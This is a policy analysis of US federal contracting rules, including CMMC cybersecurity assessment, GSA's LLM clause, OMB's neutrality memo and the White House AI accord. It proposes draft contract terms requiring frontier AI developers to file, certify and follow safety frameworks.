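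According to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026), a class deviation on September 3 made the pause binding on contracting officers. They must remove outside-assessment terms from open solicitations and existing contracts. The rule that introduced those terms took five years from its first interim version and drew 97 public comments on its later draft, but a memo set the outside assessments aside within ten months. Formal rulemaking therefore gives a mandate only modest protection if the agency that runs it no longer supports it.

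Phase 1 of the CMMC program remains in effect, and companies must continue to protect the information. The department still plans some government-led assessments but will not require new ones by outside firms, according to Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026). Companies also remain liable for false scores. In late October, the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Phase 2 was still on hold at the November hearing.

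### Four ways to check a plan

The table sets these programs beside the anti-trafficking plan. The cybersecurity column covers both the self-assessment now in force and the suspended outside assessment.

| | Anti-trafficking plan | Subcontracting plan | Affirmative action program (until 2025) | Cybersecurity plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads it | Usually nobody at the agency | Contracting officer, with a possible SBA review | Labor Department reviewers | The company, and government assessors in selected cases; outside firms if Phase 2 resumes |
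| When | If the officer asks | Before award, with reports afterward | When the office selected the establishment, about 2 percent a year | Before award and every three years, with an annual affirmation |
| Against what standard | Five elements, adapted to the contract | Negotiated percentage goals and 15 elements | Required workforce analyses and a ban on discrimination | 110 fixed requirements |
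| Cost | Little, because officials rarely look | Negotiation and regular reporting | A yearly program for each establishment, plus the reviewers' time | Up to about $593,800 for a small firm with outside certification |
| Result | Four of the six plans GAO read were incomplete | Officers rarely identified missed goals | Violations in 17 percent of reviews, nearly all settled by agreement | Unreliable self-scores; outside assessment suspended |

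Even when a program assigned officials to read plans, the review depended on their having time, training and a reason to look. Contracting officers had the subcontracting reports but did little with them. The Labor Department had specialists, but too few to visit more than a small fraction of the establishments. The Pentagon tried to avoid this shortage by having companies pay private assessors, and the cost became the main argument against the program.

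There are so few frontier developers that regulators enforcing an AI rule could check all of them instead of a sample. Cost would also matter less, since even the SBA's high estimate is about one-tenth of 1 percent of the annual revenue at which New York's framework requirement begins. Testing a frontier model could cost much more than inspecting a small manufacturer's network, but the cost is unlikely to push a leading developer out of the market.

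### How much of a safety framework an assessor could check

Outside assessment was possible in cybersecurity because the government had already written down what to check. A companion guide from NIST breaks the 110 requirements into 320 smaller statements and suggests which documents to examine, whom to interview and what to test. Two competent assessors should usually reach the same answer. For example, if a company claims to use multifactor authentication, an assessor can watch an employee log in.

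Even this list did not settle which systems were covered. At the November hearing, small contractors complained that agencies and prime contractors mark too much information as controlled, or mark it inconsistently, which forces suppliers to secure more of their systems than necessary. Lattie said the task force had concluded that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. An AI rule would also need to define its scope carefully, because a developer may train many experimental versions of a model, adjust the one it sells every few weeks, and let its own staff use a more capable one that no customer has seen.

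Model weight security is the part of a framework closest to a checklist. An assessor could check who can copy the weights, whether the company logs each copy, and whether departing employees lose access the same day. Many of the 110 requirements would transfer with little change, but they were written to stop ordinary theft. A developer whose weights would interest a foreign intelligence service would need stricter requirements.

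An assessor could also check whether a developer did what it promised. At OpenAI, for instance, an assessor could ask for the internal advisory group's dated recommendation on the model the agency is buying. But the promises would differ from company to company, and the developer with the vaguest framework would have the fewest to check. Two AI developers that had each kept their own promises might be very unequal in safety, whereas two companies with the same CMMC status have met the same requirements.

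Capability tests are harder to check than cybersecurity controls. An outsider can rerun a developer's biology test and compare the scores, which would expose invented or outdated results. A high score gives the assessor definite information about the danger, but a low score may only reflect poor prompts or too little time. Cybersecurity assessors also miss things, but they don't usually have to consider whether a better question would reveal a hidden control.

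The largest gap comes after the test, because an assessor would have no agreed list of sufficient safeguards. Existing management standards don't supply one. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, lets auditors certify that a company has a process for identifying and handling risks, but it sets no limits on dangerous capabilities. An assessor could therefore certify a developer's security and its record of following its own rules, but could at best offer an opinion on whether those rules were good enough.

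A three-year certificate would also be nearly useless for AI products, which change so often. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has criticized CMMC for relying too much on assessments at a single point in time. For AI, an annual review could cover the parts that change slowly, such as security, staffing and internal reporting, but reviewers would need to check the tests for each major release.

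The assessors would have to be independent. Under CMMC, the contractor chooses and pays the assessor, and the same firms also sell practice assessments. The program had to clarify what practice assessments may not include, to protect the assessors' impartiality, according to Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* (2026). The AI field has far fewer qualified evaluators, and they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. An evaluator that published a harsh report might not be invited back. A rule could reduce this pressure by having the agency choose the evaluator and the developer pay.

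The Pentagon still supports some forms of outside assurance. Two weeks after it ordered cybersecurity assessments out of its contracts, it issued a memo on accounting rules. According to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* (2026), the department is to set criteria for contractors' business systems and accept a certification from a registered public accounting firm in place of its own review. Accounting differs from cybersecurity in that many companies already pay accountants to audit them for investors, under standards that the accountants share.

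Agencies could take the same approach to AI by accepting the independent audits that Illinois now requires, rather than commissioning their own. This would spare developers a second audit, but agencies would then rely on whatever standard the Illinois auditors use, and those auditors also have to judge safeguards without an agreed list.

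## Current AI contract rules and a safety framework clause built from these parts

Federal agencies already include several AI requirements in their contracts. None appears to require a safety framework, but some require documents, notices and vetting that a framework rule could use.

### GSA's clause on large language models

The most detailed requirements are in GSA's clause 552.239-7001, on protecting government data in large language models (LLMs). GSA issued it on September 28, 2026, after two drafts and two rounds of public comment. According to Mondaq (2026), it applies only if the government is buying a system in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause is self-deleting: it stays in the contract but has no effect if the contractor uses a chatbot only in its own back office or the LLM is incidental to the product.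 The $40 million order for a frontier model would meet both conditions.

Most of the clause concerns data. The contractor must keep the government's data apart from other customers' data, and may not train models on it without authorization. The clause also sets deadlines for telling the government about changes and problems, as listed by Legal 500 and by FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*:

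- 30 days before adding or replacing a model;
- five business days after an outside provider gives notice that it will retire a model;
- seven days for a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance;
- 72 hours after learning of a material violation of the clause;
- 72 hours after discovering an incident affecting government data, with daily updates until the contractor resolves it.

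The seven-day notice comes closest to a safety duty. A developer that loosened its filter on biology questions would probably have to report the change. But the clause sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer whose filter had always been weak would have nothing to report.

The prime contractor must also use its best efforts to vet subcontractors that handle government data. It can show this with subcontractors' signed statements and existing audits. On the $40 million order, the reseller would check how the developer stores an agency's prompts but would have no reason to ask how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities.

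FedScoop reports that the government may run automated tests of the model for "safety," among other things, and may suspend its use at any time. These powers are optional, and agencies might use them as rarely as contracting officers use their option to request an anti-trafficking plan.

GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, did not require contractors to keep a safety framework, and none of the law firms that summarized the final clause lists such a requirement. The draft would have required contractors to supply "existing commercial documentation" on request, such as system cards, which describe a model and its tests. A contracting officer could have used that language to ask for a published framework, but not to make a vendor write one.

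### Documents about truthfulness and neutrality

OMB's memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, implements an executive order against what the president called "woke AI." It requires agencies to get enough information from vendors to judge whether an LLM is truthful and politically neutral. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) lists the vendor's acceptable use policy, training summaries and evaluation scores among the possible documents. OMB advised agencies not to ask for sensitive technical data such as model weights.

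According to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025), OMB wrote that the documents should let an agency assess a vendor's "risk management actions." That phrase could describe a safety framework, but OMB was concerned with models giving false or slanted answers, so a vendor could comply without mentioning pathogens. Hickok (2026) also criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

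OMB's enforcement terms are stronger. The Vanguard USA reports that, under the memo, agencies should treat the requirements as material to eligibility and payment, and should be able to terminate a vendor for default if it refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the requirements to those systems where practicable.

The Pentagon followed on October 20 with three templates. One helps officials choose which documents to request, and the other two supply language for solicitations and contracts. MeriTalk reports that officials may also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards, depending on the system's intended use and risk. A contractor has 15 business days to answer a notice that an output appears to violate the principles. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*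 that officials could apply the broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller contractors.

GSA has already backed away from much of this approach. Its June draft would have required a model to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool." The final clause instead requires reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective, though contractors must still supply documents tied to the principles on request. Tillipman welcomed the cut and called the neutrality requirement technically and contractually unworkable (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). A clause requiring an "adequate" framework could have the same problem, because vendors and officials would disagree about what "adequate" meant.

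### The White House accord

The accord of September 29 is closer to a safety framework than any of these contract terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and keep the models from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees both.

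On December 3, the companies and the administration agreed on the first dates, according to CNA (2026). By December 31, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for the controls, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

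The accord's first deadline falls 93 days after signing, close to the 90 days that the FAR's ethics clause gives a contractor to set up its internal control system. Both require the company to make someone responsible, check its own controls and fix the problems it finds. The accord adds an outside auditor and a board committee, which the ethics clause doesn't require, and it covers models that the government doesn't buy. But Crowell & Moring's account mentions no employee hotline, no discipline for managers who ignore the controls, and no duty to report failures to the government.

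The accord is also voluntary. An agency can act against a contractor that breaches its contract by never setting up a required control system, but the government has no contractual remedy if a signatory breaks its public promise to have an auditor by December 31, though the signatory may be embarrassed. The signatories agreed only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

The companies also plan to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. If an agency wrote the standards itself, after public comment, it would reduce those concerns and could put the standards in contracts.

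### Proposals to tie contracts to safety

Advocates and lawmakers have proposed several ways to make safety a condition of selling AI to the government. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed denying federal contracts to any company whose model fails a security review. Schoemaker's report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests using purchasing rules to enforce standards for managing AI risk, as the government already does for cybersecurity. The bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand would not cover the $40 million order, because it applies only to companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more.

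The first proposal depends on reviewers who can tell when a model has failed. If they judge wrongly, agencies will buy dangerous models or lose useful ones. Schoemaker's approach depends on detailed standards, which the government has not yet written for AI safeguards. A framework clause could start sooner because developers have already written frameworks, but they could satisfy it with weak promises.

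### Objections from suppliers

Contractors mainly object that new AI terms will make companies stop selling to the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products and services to agencies, warned GSA in April that unnecessarily burdensome terms could drive companies away and leave the government less secure. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw its rule. Even after the final revisions, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, said parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the federal market, according to Will.

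These groups would benefit from lighter terms, and the clause is too new for anyone to have counted departures. So far, leading developers seem eager to sell to the government. Within a few months of GSA's first low-cost AI deals, 43 agencies had signed up. A company that charges $1 presumably wants something else from the sale, such as future business, and may not give that up over a framework California already requires. But it would lose almost no revenue by leaving.

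A reseller could find the cost harder to bear because it would become responsible for work only the developer can do. The cost could be impossible to assign for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Professional Services Council (PSC 2026), an association of government contractors, told GSA that the agency's flow-down terms were unworkable for the developers of such models. If a contractor downloads a model and runs it for an agency, the developer gets no payment and has no reason to sign anything.

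GSA responded in part by not requiring contractors to pass its foreign-control terms to developers of fully open models, who publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The exception doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights. A framework clause could avoid the problem by regulating the contractor's choice of model. The contractor could offer an open-weight model only if its developer had published a framework and test results, or if an independent evaluator had tested the model.

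Another objection is that the duties have too little to do with the purchase. Bruce Andrews, an Nvidia executive, argued over the summer that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and GSA's final clause largely takes this approach. That approach works for data protection, because a company that never receives the government's data can't leak it. Safety duties have to follow authorship, since a reseller can't test a model while it is being trained. But the objection has merit when a rule covers models the agency will never use, which is also where the president's authority is weakest. The draft clause below therefore requires certification only for the model versions a developer supplies.

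### A buyer that wants fewer safeguards

A contracting agency may object to a developer's safeguards. In its March draft, GSA sought a license to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies." GSA did not intend to make vendors retrain their models, so a developer could have kept the refusals a model learned in training but might have had to switch off separate filters, such as one that blocks questions about making pathogens. If the same contract had required a safety framework, the developer might have had to break one term to follow the other.

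GSA dropped the broad license in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The Pentagon had reportedly made a similar demand that Anthropic allow the use of its model for "all lawful purposes." After the dispute, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. In October, Anthropic was still challenging the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk and had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

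The government can reasonably argue that its officials, not its suppliers, should decide which lawful activities it carries out. A company that sells trucks to the Army doesn't decide where the Army drives them. This argument is strongest against limits on the customer's own conduct, such as a ban on using a model for surveillance. It is weaker against safeguards that keep any user, including a careless or disloyal employee, from getting help with a biological weapon. A framework clause could protect these safeguards and leave limits on the customer's conduct to negotiation. Some cases would still be disputed, such as when a military cyber unit has good reason to want help with attacks that a developer blocks for everyone else.

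GSA's final clause may also penalize safeguards indirectly. MeriTalk reports that the clause requires contractors to disclose whether they have modified an LLM to comply with a foreign government's requirements. A developer that added safeguards to meet the EU AI Act might have to disclose them, and an official worried about foreign influence might count them against the product.

### Draft terms for the $40 million order

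GSA's planned formal rulemaking on its LLM clause would be a good opportunity to add a framework requirement. The table gives possible wording. The "reviewing office" could be the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the clause would flow down from the reseller to the developer.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Coverage | This clause applies to any purchase of access to a model on the reviewing office's published list, at any price, including commercial purchases. |
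| Contents | The developer must keep, publish and follow a written safety framework that includes the office's minimum tests. |
| Submission | The developer must file its framework with the office. The agency may not award the contract without the office's receipt. |
| Certification | For each version it supplies, the developer must certify which required tests it ran and when, which thresholds the model crossed, and any departures from the framework. |
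| Review | The office must check the certified facts for each major release. It may choose an outside assessor at the developer's expense. |
| Incident notice | Within 72 hours of learning of it, the developer must report to the office a skipped test, a crossed threshold or a repeatable failure of a safeguard. |
| Remedies | The agency may order the developer to run a missed test, withhold up to 10 percent of each payment until it does, suspend use of the model, or decline to renew. |
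| Stronger safeguards | The developer may strengthen its framework at any time. It may weaken the framework only with the office's written consent. |

### Coverage, contents and submission

The draft uses a published list to determine when it applies. The anti-trafficking and ethics clauses depend on price, place or type of purchase, which would miss most of the risk in this order, and officials still left the anti-trafficking provision out of some solicitations. GSA's "material feature" test helps exclude a word processor with a minor AI function, but it requires judgment. A list would also avoid arguments over definitions, which may become harder now that a September executive order tells officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence."

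The list would need frequent updates. If the office took three months to add a new model, agencies could buy it without the clause in the meantime. The office could reduce that gap by also listing developers, so that the clause covered their new frontier models from the day of release.

The framework could cover the ten topics in California's law. A list of topics alone would allow thin frameworks, like some of the anti-trafficking plans that auditors read, so the draft adds minimum tests. The office could start from the standards that the accord's signatories are due to have in place by January 31.

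The precedent for submission is the anti-trafficking plan, which officials could request but rarely did. Even the State Department's stricter rule did not ensure that a plan arrived before award. Under the draft clause, the developer would file its safety framework once for all its federal customers, as a company with a commercial subcontracting plan does, and the purchasing system would block any award without the filing receipt.

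The developer would file directly with the office because a reseller may not have the information. OMB acknowledged in its December memo that what an agency can learn through a distributor depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. Direct filing would also keep confidential security details from the reseller, which may sell competitors' models.

### Certification and review

Officials often failed to collect anti-trafficking certifications, and agencies disagreed about whether a general statement could replace them. The draft therefore ties each certification to a model version. GSA's clause already requires notice 30 days before a contractor replaces a model, so the developer could file the new certification with that notice. A developer that replaced its model every three months would file about four certifications during the one-year order. The draft clause would also need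 an emergency exception like GSA's, so that a developer could fix a dangerous flaw immediately and certify afterward.

The reseller would certify only that it had the developer's certification for the version it was delivering. Making the reseller vouch for biology tests it had never seen would be unfair and would add little assurance.

Review is the hardest part, because the earlier programs struggled with neglected reports, too few specialists or high costs. The draft assigns review to one office and limits it to facts the office can verify about a handful of developers.

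That would still require a staff, and the Pentagon's experience is discouraging. In a GAO survey of officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, four said their project's requirements did not align with its responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps manage education on those principles had filled only three of its 10 positions as of February, and GAO found the department unlikely to fill the rest, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey was small and some projects were at an early stage, but a staff shortage would affect a reviewing office in the same way.

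Outside assessors could do some of the work. Illinois will require audits, the accord's signatories are hiring auditors, and Crowell & Moring reports that California enacted laws in October creating a process to validate AI auditors. The office could accept a report from one of these auditors if the report covered the certified facts. The draft lets the office choose a different assessor when it doubts an auditor's independence.

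### Incident notices and remedies

The ethics clause sets no deadline for disclosure. GSA's clause does, but it mainly protects data. If a developer's AI agents broke into another company's network, GSA's incident rule would require notice only if the incident affected an LLM used for the contract and might affect government data. The draft also requires developers to report safety events, and it sends the reports to specialists. Developers must report within 72 hours of learning of the problem. GSA's deadline for reporting violations of its own clause also starts when the developer learns of them.

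Companies complain about having to report one incident several times. GSA now accepts contractors' reports under certain federal cybersecurity rules if they contain the same information and also go to the contracting officer. The office could do the same with reports a developer sends to California or New York.

The anti-trafficking clause allows termination and debarment, but an agency that depends on a model is unlikely to use either. The draft clause therefore starts by having the agency order the contractor to run the missing test and withhold part of its payment.

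On the $40 million order, payments would average about $3.3 million a month, so the agency could withhold about $333,000 from each. The reseller's share is only about $167,000 a month. The flow-down to its subcontract would therefore have to let the reseller withhold the same $333,000 from the developer. Otherwise, the reseller would lose money over a test it had no power to run.

Withholding payment would do nothing on a $1 contract. GSA's cap on a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs would also leave little to recover. When the government terminates for cause, the cap is 25 percent of the order, which is as much as $10 million here but 25 cents on a $1 deal. For nearly free models, the agency would have to rely on suspending use and publicly recording the violation. That record should name the developer, not the reseller.

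A developer that reported its own lapse and corrected it should get a lighter remedy, as a contractor can under the anti-trafficking clause.

The wording on stronger safeguards has no direct precedent in the two existing clauses. It addresses the problem in GSA's March draft. If a framework were an ordinary contract term, the agency could refuse to let a developer tighten it, or offer to renew only if the developer loosened it. Requiring the office's consent would give that decision to specialists and leave a written record. A military customer could still request an exception for a particular unit. But this protection depends on the office's independence, since an administration that wanted fewer safeguards could direct the office to agree.

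### GAO's questions about the contract file

Suppose GAO's auditors opened the file on this order a year after award and asked the questions they had asked about the anti-trafficking contracts.

Contracting officers would probably find the clause, since software could insert it whenever an order named a listed model. They would be most likely to miss it when an order doesn't name the model. A reseller might describe its product as an "AI assistant" that sends each request to one of several models, and the officer might not know that one of them is on the list. The purchasing system could require the vendor to name every model in the product.

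Next, the auditors would check whether the solicitation told bidders about the certification. Officials would be less likely to leave out this notice if the purchasing system added the certification provision whenever it added the clause.

The certifications would be easier to find than those in GAO's review, because they would be in the office's records instead of an individual officer's files. Auditors could compare their dates with the dates of model changes. The first certification would be on time if the system blocked the award without it. Later ones would be less certain to be on time, since no award would depend on them and the agency would already be using the model. An automatic warning when a developer gave notice of a new model without certifying it would catch some late certifications, but someone would have to act on it.

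Under the anti-trafficking rules, the auditors also looked for signs that officials had talked with the contractor, visited the site or interviewed workers. For this order, a contracting officer could do little useful checking, so the auditors would need to look in the office's files for interviews with the developer's testers, a rerun of at least one test, or an assessor's report. If they found only a record of receiving the framework, the office would have repeated the mistake of collecting a plan without using it.

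They could easily check whether the framework was complete by comparing it with the required topics and minimum tests, but they would need technical experts to judge its thresholds.

GAO also found violations that agencies had failed to refer or record. Under a safety framework clause, auditors could compare the developer's incident reports with the public record and with the payments the agency had withheld. If the office knew about a skipped test and the agency still paid every invoice in full, the file should contain a signed explanation from the official who decided to keep paying.
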